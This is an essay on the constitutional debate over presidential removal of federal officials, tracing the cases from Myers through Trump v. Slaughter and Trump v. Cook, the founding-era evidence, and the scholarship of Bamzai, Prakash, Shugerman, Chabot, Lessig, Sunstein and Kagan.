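# The scholarly debate over presidential removal power and independent agencies, and what it implies for an AI regulator

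## The removal question and the law after Trump v. Slaughter

The removal power is the authority to dismiss U.S. federal officials. Americans have argued since 1789 over whether Congress may restrict the President's use of it. The answer determines whether Congress can create independent agencies, so it matters to the design of any new regulator, including one for artificial intelligence. An independent agency is a federal agency, usually led by a multimember commission, whose heads Congress meant to protect from dismissal at will, meaning for any reason or none. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court resolved most of the practical question in the President's favor in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices.

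### A gap in the text

The Constitution has detailed rules for appointing officials. The President nominates principal officers, such as agency heads, and the Senate confirms them. Inferior officers work under someone below the President, and Congress may let others appoint them. The only removal process in the text is impeachment. No clause covers who may fire an executive official who has not been impeached.

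Each side fills the gap with a different part of the Constitution. Supporters of presidential control start from Article II, whose opening Vesting Clause places "the executive Power" in a President and whose Take Care Clause makes the President responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. Their unitary executive theory holds that all executive power belongs to the President, who must therefore control those who exercise it and, in most versions, be able to dismiss them. Defenders of Congress start from the Necessary and Proper Clause of Article I, which lets Congress pass laws needed to carry out the powers of the federal government. Congress creates the agencies, and on this view it may also decide how securely their heads hold office.

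The usual tool is for-cause protection, a statute that lets the President dismiss an official only for stated reasons. The FTC has been the standard example since 1914. It has five commissioners, who serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. Congress allowed the President to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," a list that does not include disagreement over policy. These features depend on one another. Long terms mean a new President inherits commissioners, and the party limit means some of them will probably be opponents, but without for-cause protection the President can fire those opponents.

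Congress had used the same three grounds in 1887 for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. By 2026 dozens of agencies had commissioners or board members with some version of the protection.

### The cases before Slaughter

*Myers v. United States* (1926) arose after President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 law required. Myers sued for his pay and lost. Chief Justice Taft, a former President, wrote that the President must be able to remove subordinates for whom he can no longer be responsible. Because the 1876 law gave the Senate a veto over firings and did not list grounds for dismissal, lawyers have disagreed ever since about whether *Myers* bars only that kind of veto or all limits on the President's removal power.

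Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court took the narrower view. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into his term without stating a cause. After Humphrey died, his executor sued for the unpaid salary, and a unanimous Court ruled for the estate. Justice Sutherland reasoned that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" because it helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped courts by recommending remedies. He concluded that its commissioners exercised no part of the executive power, so *Myers* did not apply to them.

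*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) kept the result of *Humphrey's Executor* but dropped much of its reasoning. The Court voted 7–1 to uphold for-cause protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated high executive officials. Chief Justice Rehnquist replaced the "quasi" labels with a looser test of whether the protection interferes with the President's ability to do his constitutional job. He also conceded in a footnote that the FTC's powers, even those of 1935, would now count as executive at least to some degree. That concession helped the independent counsel, but it removed the premise of *Humphrey's Executor*.

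The Court then began striking protections down. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), it rejected a double layer of protection for a board inside the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission could remove board members only for cause, and the Court treated the commissioners as having for-cause protection too. *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) rejected protection for the Bureau's single director. The Court now described removal at will as the general rule, with exceptions for inferior officers and for expert commissions like the FTC. Three Justices in that majority (Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh) suggested that Congress could repair the Bureau by turning it into a commission, an option all three voted to close off in 2026.

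### Trump v. Slaughter

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the previous one resigned, as is customary, leaving two commissioners from each party. In March he fired the remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and that he was acting under Article II, but he did not accuse them of any of the three statutory faults. Both sued, though Bedoya later resigned and dropped out of the case. Slaughter won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*.

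The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Chief Justice Roberts argued from the structure of Article II, which gives the executive power to the President alone. Because the President cannot execute the laws alone, he must work through officers. If those officers could use his power against his wishes, voters could no longer hold him responsible for what the government does. The President must therefore be able to remove them at will. Roberts also relied on founding-era history, above all the Decision of 1789, the First Congress's votes on how the heads of the first departments could be removed.

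He then went through what the FTC does and classed three of its functions as executive:

- It writes binding rules. Congress left it to the commission to spell out which business practices are "unfair or deceptive", for instance, and how websites must obtain parental consent before collecting children's data.
- It adjudicates in-house. The FTC investigates a company, decides the case itself, and can require compliance, on pain of a fine, before any court has looked at the matter.
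- It sues in federal court on behalf of the United States and chooses which remedies to seek. One such suit ended in a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

Roberts did not explicitly say whether one of these functions alone would have been enough. It probably would have been, because the only agencies he left under *Humphrey's Executor* are those that exercise "no part of the executive power", and he rejected the idea that a power can be partly executive.

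Roberts treated precedent in two steps, which is odd. He first argued that later cases had already reduced *Humphrey's Executor* to that small remainder, then added that if anything more was left, "we overrule it." Courts deciding whether to overrule a precedent normally weigh the quality of its reasoning, its fit with other cases, whether judges can apply it, and how far people have relied on it. Roberts found that all four counted against keeping the case. Congress had relied on it when designing agencies, but in his view the power Congress relied on belonged to the President.

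Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She pointed out that Congress had used this structure for about 140 years, in laws signed by more than a dozen Presidents. Within weeks of *Humphrey's Executor*, the House had amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to take advantage of the ruling. She also denied that the FTC had outgrown the precedent, since in 1935 it could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement actions. Roberts answered the argument from long practice by citing *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Court struck down the legislative veto even though Congress had enacted nearly 300 such provisions over 50 years. Sotomayor replied that *Chadha* enforced explicit constitutional text on how bills become law, and that no comparable text exists on removal.

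The case against *Humphrey's Executor* looks stronger on the decision's original reasoning, and the case for it looks stronger on history and precedent. Nobody in the case, including Slaughter, defended the old claim that the FTC exercises no executive power, so *Humphrey's Executor* could not survive on that reasoning. But Roberts's remark that the Court was only recognizing "what has been clear for a century" is hard to reconcile with the ninety years in which Congress legislated on the opposite assumption. It is also hard to reconcile with *Seila Law*, which had listed expert commissions as an exception just six years earlier.

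As a fallback, Slaughter argued that courts should accept any removal protection that Congress reasonably thinks an agency needs. Roberts objected that Congress could then put the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Justice Department, beyond the President's control. Sotomayor noted that Congress had not done so while *Humphrey's Executor* was law, and she thought courts could still step in if a statute kept a President from doing his constitutional job.

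The ruling leaves the FTC and the other commissions in place but makes their heads removable at will. Sotomayor expected the same result for agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. At the time of the decision the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans.

### What the Court left open

Roberts declined to define the outer bounds of executive power because he thought the FTC fell well inside them. But he repeated a distinction from an earlier case between the power to bring lawsuits and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an office may hold merely to assist Congress. A body that only studies and reports might therefore keep its protection from removal.

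He also left open the question of "non-Article III courts", such as the Tax Court, which Congress created outside the article that gives ordinary federal judges tenure during good behavior. The government itself had said that the judges of these courts raise different questions. Justice Thomas refused to join the part of the opinion with these reservations, so only five of the six Justices in the majority support them.

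Protections for inferior officers and the civil service are less certain, because the majority did not discuss them. *United States v. Perkins* (1886) still supports protection for inferior officers appointed by a department head, but Sotomayor doubted that it is safe. If the President must sit at the top of an unbroken chain of command, a protected official further down breaks the chain just as a protected commissioner does. The government's lawyer accepted at oral argument that the logic of his position extended to inferior officers. The Court has not gone that far, and *Slaughter* did not overrule *Perkins*.

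### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was firing Cook over an allegation of mortgage fraud that predated her time at the bank. A district court ordered that she stay in office while she sued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

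Accounts of the result differ. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, described a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now*, presented the Federal Reserve as the one important exception to the President's new removal power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) went further, listing the constitutionality of the governors' removal protection among the Court's holdings.

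The opinion supports all three. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Justices refused the government's request on the narrow ground that the statute gave Cook a right to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. A social media post demanding her resignation did not meet that standard. They also concluded that courts may review whether cause exists, that cause sets a "substantial threshold", and that judges may keep a governor in office during the lawsuit. The opinion expressly upholds the for-cause protection under the Constitution, though it does not fully define cause or decide whether the President had it.

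The standing of that last part is a little awkward because the government had not challenged the protection, and Roberts reached the issue only because Thomas raised it in dissent. Justice Barrett objected that the issue lay outside the case, and a future litigant might argue that the passage was unnecessary to the result. Still, five Justices joined it, and Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that leaving the question open would risk economic turmoil.

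The Court's justification is historical. The First Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 under directors who answered only to private stockholders. The President could appoint and remove only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank, chartered in 1816. Roberts drew from this history the principle that monetary policy should be free of political interference.

Sotomayor, who had joined the majority in *Cook*, argued in her *Slaughter* dissent that the exception for the Federal Reserve was ad hoc. If the founders thought some functions needed distance from politics, why should only monetary policy qualify? And how does the exception apply to the Fed's other functions? The Fed can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks much like the enforcement power that led the FTC to lose its protection. Thomas saw a similar inconsistency but concluded that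 the Fed's governors should lose their protection too. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

The charge is partly right. The exception has a principle, but it comes from history rather than the logic of *Slaughter*. Roberts argued that the founding generation accepted an independent central bank, not that the governors lack executive power. He warned in a footnote that the ruling did not cover new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service inferred that officials at other agencies may now need their own founding-era analogue, though few modern regulators have an obvious one.

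### Who argues what

Much of the reasoning on both sides comes from a longer scholarly debate, and the *Slaughter* opinions cite most of its main participants.

- Aditya Bamzai and Saikrishna Prakash argue that the Constitution itself gives the President a power to remove executive officers.
- Jed Shugerman argues that the founding-era record does not establish an unlimited removal power.
- Christine Kexel Chabot argues that the founding generation created agencies with real independence from the President.
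- Lawrence Lessig and Cass Sunstein argued in 1994 that the better case for presidential control comes from how modern government works, not from the founding.
- Elena Kagan, as a law professor in 2001, defended what she called presidential administration: a President's direction of agency policy through review, directives and public ownership of the results.

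## Whether founding-era evidence gives the President a removal power

The founding-era evidence bears on two questions: whether the President may dismiss an executive officer without the Senate's agreement, and whether Congress may limit the reasons for dismissal. These questions are separate, though people often conflate them, because a President could have the power to act alone and still need a good reason. Most of the early evidence that favors the President concerns the Senate's role, while *Trump v. Slaughter* was about the reasons for dismissal.

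### The meaning of "executive Power"

Bamzai and Prakash (2023) make the fullest recent case for a presidential removal power in *The Executive Power of Removal*. They argue that Americans of the 1780s used "executive power" to mean a familiar bundle of powers, so a constitution could grant it without listing them. On their account, the main power was carrying out the laws, but the bundle also included appointments, pardons, military command, foreign affairs and removal, because chief executives usually handled them. Delaware, Maryland and North Carolina listed a few powers for their executives and then added the "other" executive powers, which would be odd if the phrase had no content of its own.

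Bamzai and Prakash begin their evidence on removal with England. The Crown could grant an office to a person and his heirs, for life, during good behavior, or at pleasure. It could dismiss anyone who held office at pleasure, and they say most high executive officers did. Some states had similar rules. Maryland's governor, for instance, could remove any civil officer who did not hold office during good behavior.

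Jed Shugerman disputes the English part in *Venality* (2024). Venality was the treatment of public offices as property that holders could buy and sell. Shugerman found that the Crown could not remove many high officers, including department heads. His account differs from Bamzai and Prakash's partly in emphasis, since they also mention offices granted for life or as hereditary. But if exceptions were common even among high officers, it is harder to claim that a reader in 1788 would have taken "executive power" to include the power to fire every subordinate.

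A bigger problem for the President's side is that, by the eighteenth century, Parliament could set the tenure of royal officers by statute. Bamzai and Prakash admit that such statutes could displace the usual rule, and Justice Sotomayor quoted that admission in her dissent. They answer that Parliament could change any part of the English constitution by ordinary legislation, whereas Congress cannot change the U.S. Constitution that way. Virginia and Georgia required their executives to use their powers "according to the laws" of the state, which left room for legislators to limit those powers. Article II attaches no such phrase to the executive power.

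This is a fair answer, but it no longer rests on English practice. If the Crown never had a removal power that was protected from the legislature, the President cannot have inherited one through the phrase "executive power." The protection against Congress has to come from the design of the new Constitution. Christine Kexel Chabot points out in *Interring the Unitary Executive* (2022) that the Constitution took several royal powers, including the power to create offices, away from the executive and gave them to Congress.

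Bamzai and Prakash therefore need to show a limit on Congress's power. They say the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress help carry out the other branches' powers but not reassign or shrink them. If Congress could use the clause to restrict the grounds for presidential removals, they argue, it could equally restrict the grounds for pardons, court judgments, or the Senate's own removals by impeachment. *How to Think About the Removal Power*, their 2024 reply to critics, adds the practical worry that a temporary majority could give an officer life tenure, subject only to impeachment, and so keep control of part of the bureaucracy long after losing an election.

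Sotomayor responded that the pardon power is a poor comparison. The Constitution mentions it explicitly, and English history and unbroken American practice support treating it as beyond Congress's control. Removal has no such clause, and it concerns offices that Congress created. The comparison therefore assumes that removal is also beyond Congress's control, which is the point in dispute. The worry about life tenure is more serious, but it would justify a rule against extreme protections from removal rather than all of them.

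Shugerman has also challenged the use of the Take Care Clause. In *The Misuse of Ratification-Era Sources by Unitary Executive Theorists* (2025), he argues that "faithful execution" came from centuries of English law that limited officials' discretion, much as the law limits a trustee. On this reading, the clause gives the President a duty and no extra power. This weakens Chief Justice Roberts's argument, which relied on the clause, more than Bamzai and Prakash's, which treats faithful execution as secondary. Even if the clause did support a removal power, it would add little, because an officer who refuses to execute the law faithfully is probably guilty of neglect or malfeasance, and both were already grounds for removing an FTC commissioner.

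Statements from the ratification period support both sides. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 77 that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts thought "displace" might have meant "replace", but Bamzai and Prakash acknowledge that most readers take it to mean "remove". They also cite a letter reporting that Hamilton had changed his mind by June 1789. Roberts quoted Thomas Jefferson's 1780 remark that the power to remove executive officers is inherent in the executive. Bamzai and Prakash note that Jefferson was writing about military officers, which Roberts did not mention.

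In 1784 Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, which reviewed whether the state government had obeyed its constitution, issued a report that Bamzai and Prakash read as calling removal an executive power. In *Removal Rehashed*, Rosenblum and Katz (2023) found little evidence for this reading or for Bamzai and Prakash's other main claims. They thought the report probably meant nearly the opposite, though they granted in a footnote that one passage might support Bamzai and Prakash's reading. Bamzai and Prakash replied by citing an 1817 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that people had generally supposed the governor could remove officers who lacked good-behavior tenure. The decision helps their case somewhat, but it came thirty years after the Convention.

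The Supreme Court majority adopted the broad view that removal at will was part of what "executive power" meant in 1788. The dissenters accepted that the President has a default power to remove but denied that anyone at the founding had put it beyond Congress's control. Rebecca Slaughter's lawyer had conceded that default power at oral argument. So by 2026 hardly anyone in the case disputed that the President has some removal power, and the main disagreement was over whether a statute could limit it.

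### The votes of June 1789

The First Congress had to deal with removal when it created the Department of Foreign Affairs. The draft bill made the department's Secretary "removable" by the President, and the House argued about that phrase for days. Its members took four positions:

- Impeachment was the only way to remove an officer.
- The Senate had to agree to a removal, because it shared in the appointment.
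- The Constitution left the choice to Congress, which could give the power to the President or to someone else.
- The Constitution had already given the power to the President, mainly through the grant of executive power. James Madison led this group.

The *Annals of Congress*, a later compilation of the early debates, gives the following counts.

| Date | Question before the House | Result |
|---|---|---|
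| 19 June | Strike the phrase making the Secretary removable by the President (in committee of the whole House) | Failed, 20–34 |
| 22 June | Add a clause on who keeps the department's papers whenever the President removes the Secretary | Passed, 30–18 |
| 22 June | Strike the phrase making the Secretary removable by the President | Passed, 31–19 |
| 24 June | Pass the amended bill | Passed, 29–22 |

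Egbert Benson, an ally of Madison, proposed both changes of 22 June. He feared that the original phrase looked like a grant by Congress of a power that, in his view, the President already had. The new clause merely assumed that the President would sometimes remove the Secretary.

Madison's group could win both votes without being a majority, because a different coalition could pass each change. The clause about papers presupposed presidential removal without stating where the power came from, so members who wanted Congress to decide could vote for it along with Madison's group. On the deletion, Madison's group could lose the members who wanted an explicit grant from Congress and still win, because it could gain members who opposed presidential removal altogether and had wanted the phrase gone on 19 June.

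Thirty members backed the new clause and 19 opposed the deletion. If all 19 had also backed the clause, only 11 members would have supported both changes. In *The Indecisions of 1789* (2023), Shugerman estimates that about a third of the House believed the Constitution itself gave the President the power.

Shugerman also thinks the vagueness was deliberate. Madison's side first defended the original phrase as a correct explanation of the Constitution, then asked the House to delete it. In Shugerman's view, they retreated to wording that members with incompatible theories could accept, and Congress moved on to other urgent business.

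There are some good replies. Benson told the House that he wanted to "establish a legislative construction of the Constitution". A vote against deleting the original phrase also does not prove that a member rejected the constitutional theory, since Madison had thought the phrase consistent with it. And some opponents of the theory acknowledged that it had prevailed. Theodore Sedgwick had argued that the choice belonged to Congress, but after the House passed the bill he said the majority had decided that all officers in executive business should depend on the President's will. Richard Bland Lee, another opponent, wrote that the House had determined that the President "had, or ought to have" the power under a fair reading of the Constitution.

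Congress then used the same wording for the War and Treasury departments. In the Senate, Vice President John Adams broke ties to save the removal language in the Foreign Affairs bill. Shugerman probably has the better account of what individual members believed, and Bamzai and Prakash the better account of what people later thought Congress had decided.

Presidential practice is firmer evidence than the votes. George Washington removed almost twenty officers, including tax collectors, diplomats and a consul, though no statute authorized the removals. He also issued commissions, the formal documents of appointment, stating that executive officers served during the President's pleasure. Adams removed more than two dozen officers and Jefferson more than a hundred. Bamzai and Prakash know of no member of Congress who objected that these Presidents lacked the power to remove them.

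Rosenblum and Katz objected that many early removals took effect only when the Senate confirmed a successor, so the new appointment is what removed the old officer. Bamzai and Prakash replied that in several prominent cases the President acted without the Senate. If so, the objection reduces the number of clear examples but does not show that the practice didn't exist.

The President's side therefore has a much stronger case on removal without the Senate, and both sides of the Supreme Court accepted that point. Roberts went further, saying that Madison's group "emerged victorious". Sotomayor agreed that the final wording assumed a President could remove officers without an express grant or the Senate's involvement, but she thought it decided nothing else. She asked why Congress had spent days debating the matter if the Constitution's text had already settled it.

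### Whether Congress may limit the grounds

None of the House votes concerned a for-cause rule, since neither the draft bill nor the amendments proposed one. Prakash recognized this in *New Light on the Decision of 1789* (2006), concluding that the decision "did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority to modify" the President's removal power. Sotomayor quoted the passage against the majority and added that nearly every scholar who had studied the episode agreed.

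The quotation is awkward for Roberts, who cited Bamzai and Prakash's later article in his account of 1789. But he cited it only for the claim that the 1789 laws implicitly endorsed a constitutional power to remove. That claim alone does not rule out for-cause protection, so Roberts also argued that the questions of whether the President has this power and whether Congress can restrict it were "one and the same." He reasoned that if removal belongs to the executive power, Congress can no more restrict it than it can restrict the veto.

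Some people in 1789 reasoned this way. Madison said the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" the President's executive authority. Benson wanted to delete the original phrase partly because a power granted by statute could be changed by statute. Roberts attributed that concern about "legislative instability" to John Marshall, who discussed the episode in his 1807 biography of Washington. The longer extract in Bamzai and Prakash shows that Marshall was reporting Benson's reasons, though he added that the law had always been considered a full expression of Congress's view. So the leaders of the winning side probably believed that Congress could not limit the power, but their belief does not show that Congress decided the question.

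Later officials did not treat the matter as closed. In 1818 Attorney General William Wirt advised President Monroe that he could remove an officer at will where the statute was silent, reasoning that Congress says so clearly when it wants a more permanent tenure. In 1835 Daniel Webster accepted that the President could remove officers without the Senate, but he thought Congress could require a conviction for misbehavior before a customs collector was removed. He thought even a similar law for the Attorney General would be constitutional, though unwise. Henry Clay and John C. Calhoun also thought Congress could regulate removals. Roberts responded by citing an 1850 speech in which Webster called the President's power settled and independent of Congress's control. Justice Joseph Story's 1833 treatise does not clearly support either side. He described Congress's power to protect an officer's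 tenure as a question, then wrote in a footnote that the vote of 1789 "seems" to have answered it in the President's favor.

Prakash's 2006 concession is consistent with the conclusion he now shares with Bamzai, because the concession was about what the First Congress decided and the later argument is mainly about what the Constitution means. Bamzai and Prakash rely on the grant of executive power, on the limits they find in the Necessary and Proper Clause, and on the fact that early Congresses did not restrict the removal of executive officers. But without a vote on the point, their conclusion depends on a structural inference and on Congress's inaction, which might only mean that Congress saw no need for protections.

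They are also more cautious than the Court. They write that other readings are possible and claim only that theirs best fits the text, structure, history and early practice. They leave open whether the President may remove inferior officers whom someone else appointed. Roberts used their history without the same hedging and claimed more than it supports.

### Early offices with some independence

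Chabot reasons that if the founding generation had thought the President must be able to remove everyone who exercises executive power, it would have built its agencies that way. Her main counterexample, in *Is the Federal Reserve Constitutional?* (2020), is the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to buy back federal debt. Its five members were the Vice President, the Chief Justice, the Secretary of State, the Secretary of the Treasury and the Attorney General. The President could fire the last three, but he could not dismiss the Vice President or the Chief Justice from their main posts.

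In *Interring the Unitary Executive*, Chabot extended the search to the First Congress's statutes more generally, and argues that Congress often gave executive work to people whom the President could not remove or fully direct. In her dissent, Sotomayor cited the Sinking Fund Commission and a board for the Mint, set up under a 1792 law, that also included the Chief Justice.

Roberts, citing Bamzai and Prakash, replied that the President could have removed the Chief Justice or the Vice President from the commission while leaving him in his main office. Sotomayor objected that there is no evidence this ever happened. Even if it had, the President could not have appointed another Chief Justice or Vice President to fill the seat, so the commission would have been a member short. Roberts saw no constitutional problem in that, because in his view the President would be responsible for whichever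 members remained.

The commission is useful evidence, but it differs greatly from the FTC. The President could replace three of its five members at will, which gave him a majority, and the 1790 act also required his approval for the debt purchases. Still, the commission shows that Congress, with Washington's signature, was willing to give votes on executive business to two people the President could not remove. Roberts offered no example of a President using his ouster theory, though the theory may be right.

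The Revolutionary War Debt Commission, also from 1790, looks more like a modern agency. Its three commissioners settled accounts between the federal government and the states, and nobody could review their decisions. Hamilton called them "distinct and Independant Officers". Roberts read this as independence from the Treasury and noted that the President had appointed all three and that the statute did not limit removal. Sotomayor pointed to a provision keeping them in office until July 1792. She relied on Jane Manners and Lev Menand, who argued in *The Three Permissions* (2021) that a fixed term at the founding normally ruled out earlier removal. An 1820 law fits their theory. It gave many officers four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, and the "but" suggests that the term alone would have protected them.

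*Marbury v. Madison* (1803) also seems to support limits on removal. Marshall wrote that the President could not remove at will a justice of the peace who had a five-year term. Roberts answered that these justices used the judicial power of the District of Columbia, so the case did not concern executive officers. According to Bamzai and Prakash, Jefferson fired all of the justices of the peace, so he apparently did not feel bound in any event.

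Both sides cite the 1789 debate over the Comptroller of the Treasury. Madison told the House that the office was partly judicial, and that there might be "strong reasons" for its holder not to serve at the executive's pleasure. *Humphrey's Executor* and the *Slaughter* dissent both cite the remark. But as Roberts pointed out, Madison proposed a term of years "unless sooner removed by the President". He wanted the Comptroller to depend on the President, who could fire him, and also on the Senate, which would have to approve his reappointment. Still, if a fixed term alone gave no protection from removal, it is not obvious why Madison needed to include the exception.

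Washington commissioned two Comptrollers to serve at his pleasure. Yet Jefferson wrote as President in 1808 that he had no right to interfere with the Comptroller's work, and that the Comptroller would no more take direction from him than a Supreme Court judge would. An early President could apparently have the power to fire an officer and still think it improper to tell him what to decide.

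## Lessig, Sunstein and Kagan on presidential control of modern agencies

Prakash (2009), in *Fragmented Features of the Constitution's Unitary Executive*, also distinguished the power to remove an officer from the power to direct his decisions. He identified three claims in the unitary executive theory: the President may carry out any federal law himself, direct every executive officer who does so, and remove those officers. *Trump v. Slaughter* was about removal, while Kagan wrote mostly about direction.

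### The argument from changed circumstances

Lessig and Sunstein (1994), in *The President and the Administration*, denied that the founders had adopted a strongly unitary executive, but argued that modern government might call for one anyway. Sunstein and Vermeule (2021), in *The Unitary Executive*, later explained that a strongly unitary executive gives the President unrestricted power to remove the high officials who implement federal law. Under a weakly unitary executive, Congress may restrict removal as long as the President can still do his constitutional job.

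Lessig and Sunstein's historical claim depends on distinguishing executive from administrative tasks. Executive tasks were those the Constitution gave to the President, such as commanding the military and conducting foreign affairs. Administrative tasks, such as keeping the public accounts, came from statutes, and Congress had wide freedom to decide who controlled them. The evidence from the 1789 laws is mixed. In their titles, Congress called Foreign Affairs and War "executive" departments but did not use the word for the Treasury, and it required the Treasury Secretary to report to Congress directly. Those differences fit the distinction, but the Treasury law had the same removal wording as the other two.

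The next step in the argument is that agencies now make policy. Like the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) works under a vague statute. It must license broadcasters in the public interest and decide for itself what that requires, which people disagree about for political reasons. An independent commission that writes rules for a whole industry might do a lot of damage to democratic accountability, even though an independent official who checked the government's bills in 1790 did little.

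Lessig and Sunstein then compare being faithful to the founders once the facts have changed to translation, in which the translator changes the words to keep the meaning. If the founders wanted an accountable and well-coordinated government, keeping those commitments today may require more presidential control than the founders provided.

This reasoning most weakens the case for the independence of commissions that make broad policy, such as the FTC and the FCC. It hardly weakens the case for bodies that only decide individual claims, such as the War Claims Commission, which compensated Americans imprisoned or interned during the Second World War. People with pending claims have good reason to want politicians kept out of those decisions. The Federal Reserve is harder to place because it makes policy for the whole economy, but short-term political pressure could make that policy worse.

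The weak point is the choice of which commitments to translate. The founders wanted accountability and coordination, but they also feared concentrated power. Someone who starts from that fear could use the same method to argue that a President with a vast bureaucracy needs more checks than Washington did.

### The originalist reply

Calabresi and Prakash responded to Lessig and Sunstein in *The President's Power to Execute the Laws* (1994). They objected to the method, arguing that the constitutional text should come first, and that it has no room for a separate category of administration. On their reading, the text recognizes three kinds of power and three matching kinds of institution, so work that is neither legislative nor judicial must be executive and belong to the President.

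*Brief of the Honorable Edwin Meese III* (Meese, Mukasey and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to *Slaughter*. Calabresi was one of its four signatories, alongside two former attorneys general. The brief compares the opening clauses of the first three articles. Congress receives only the legislative powers "herein granted", and the judicial power goes to a Supreme Court and whatever lower courts Congress creates. Article II has neither limit. It gives the executive power to one President and does not mention inferior officers who might share it.

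The brief then argues by elimination that Slaughter exercised executive power. She could not have been legislating, because that takes a vote of both houses and presentment to the President. She also could not have been exercising the judicial power, because she did not hold office during good behavior.

The signatories also argued that the power to direct officials is of little practical use without the power to fire them, because officials have sometimes ignored presidential orders. They compared for-cause protection to tenure at a major university, and said Presidents rarely try to dismiss a protected commissioner because the process would take too long.

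The argument by elimination shows that the FTC exercises executive power, which nobody in *Slaughter* denied. It does not show that executive power includes a right to fire people without limits from Congress. That claim still depends on the founding-era evidence or the practical argument. The practical argument shows that some removal power is necessary, but a for-cause rule that covered disobedience to lawful orders might be enough.

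The originalist position was fairly new as an organized theory. In *The Political Economy of the Removal Power*, Sitaraman (2020) traced its rise from near absence in the 1970s to a major place in legal debate by the 1990s and 2000s, which he attributed to the Reagan and George W. Bush administrations and a deliberate effort by legal scholars. The theory's newness does not make it wrong, but it does make it harder to claim that the question had been settled all along.

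Prakash has since become worried about how much power Presidents have. Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) compared his warnings about presidential lawlessness with his work on the unitary executive and found it hard to see how he could hold both views. Prakash sees no inconsistency, and logically he is probably right, since a person can think that the President must control the executive branch and also that the branch has grown too powerful. But if the branch does not shrink, giving the President control of it makes that problem worse.

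### Presidential administration

*Presidential Administration* (Kagan 2001) starts from what Presidents were already doing. Kagan had been deputy director of President Clinton's Domestic Policy Council and had taken part in some of the actions she described. In *Supreme Court Nominee Elena Kagan*, the Congressional Research Service treated the article as the fullest statement of her views on executive power.

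In her account, three tools were turning agencies' regulatory work into an extension of the President's own policy and political agenda:

- **Regulatory review.** Since 1981, executive agencies have had to send their most important proposed rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which is part of the President's budget office. Reagan started this system and Clinton kept it, with changes, in a 1993 order.
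- **Directives.** Clinton sent agency heads written instructions to take particular actions, such as proposing a rule on a given subject.
- **Public ownership.** Clinton announced agency actions as his own. One was the Food and Drug Administration's 1995 proposal to restrict the marketing of tobacco to children.

Reagan had mostly used review to hold regulation back. Clinton, who faced a Republican Congress for six of his eight years, also used presidential control to start new regulation. So presidential control does not necessarily favor one party's policies. Sitaraman similarly argues that presidents of either party can use removal to replace officials they disagree with.

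Kagan argued that presidential control of agencies improves accountability, because voters can see who is responsible for a policy and because the President, unlike agency staff, answers to a national electorate. She also argued that it makes government more effective, since a President can set priorities across agencies, reconcile conflicting policies and push a slow bureaucracy to act.

### Her rule for reading statutes

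Congress usually gives regulatory power to a named official. For example, a statute might say that the Secretary of Labor "shall" issue safety rules. If the President and the Secretary want different rules, whose decision counts?

Kagan thought courts should presume that Congress left the President free to direct a cabinet secretary. Congress knows that a secretary is the President's subordinate and can be fired, so it probably expects the President to have the final say. She presumed the opposite for independent agencies, because a Congress that protected commissioners from removal presumably did not want the President to dictate their decisions.

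Both halves of the rule are claims about what Congress meant, so Congress can change the result by writing a different statute. Kagan did not argue that the Constitution forbids independent agencies. Strauss, surveying the debate, placed her among scholars who deny that the Constitution itself lets the President make such decisions but would presume that Congress wants him to. He put Lessig and Sunstein in the same group. In a milder use of their argument, changed circumstances can be a reason to read unclear statutes in the President's favor without being a reason to strike down clear ones.

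Strauss belongs to a rival group, with Cynthia Farina and Kevin Stack. They see the President as an overseer who may consult, question and persuade an official but may not make the official's decision unless a statute says so. Stack's main evidence is that Congress sometimes gives a power to the President by name, or requires his approval before an official acts. Congress would seem to have little reason to do this if the President could always direct the official anyway. This is a serious problem for Kagan's presumption, though Congress may not choose its words that carefully.

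*Slaughter* complicates Kagan's rule. She inferred from removal protection that Congress did not want the President directing a commission. The Court has now struck down the protection, but that cannot change what Congress wanted when it created the FTC in 1914. On her reasoning, the President might be able to fire an FTC commissioner but still have no legal right to make the commissioner's decision. Jefferson took a similar view of the Comptroller. In practice, the threat of dismissal may make the difference small, but it could still matter in court if a President issued an order in his own name and a company challenged it.

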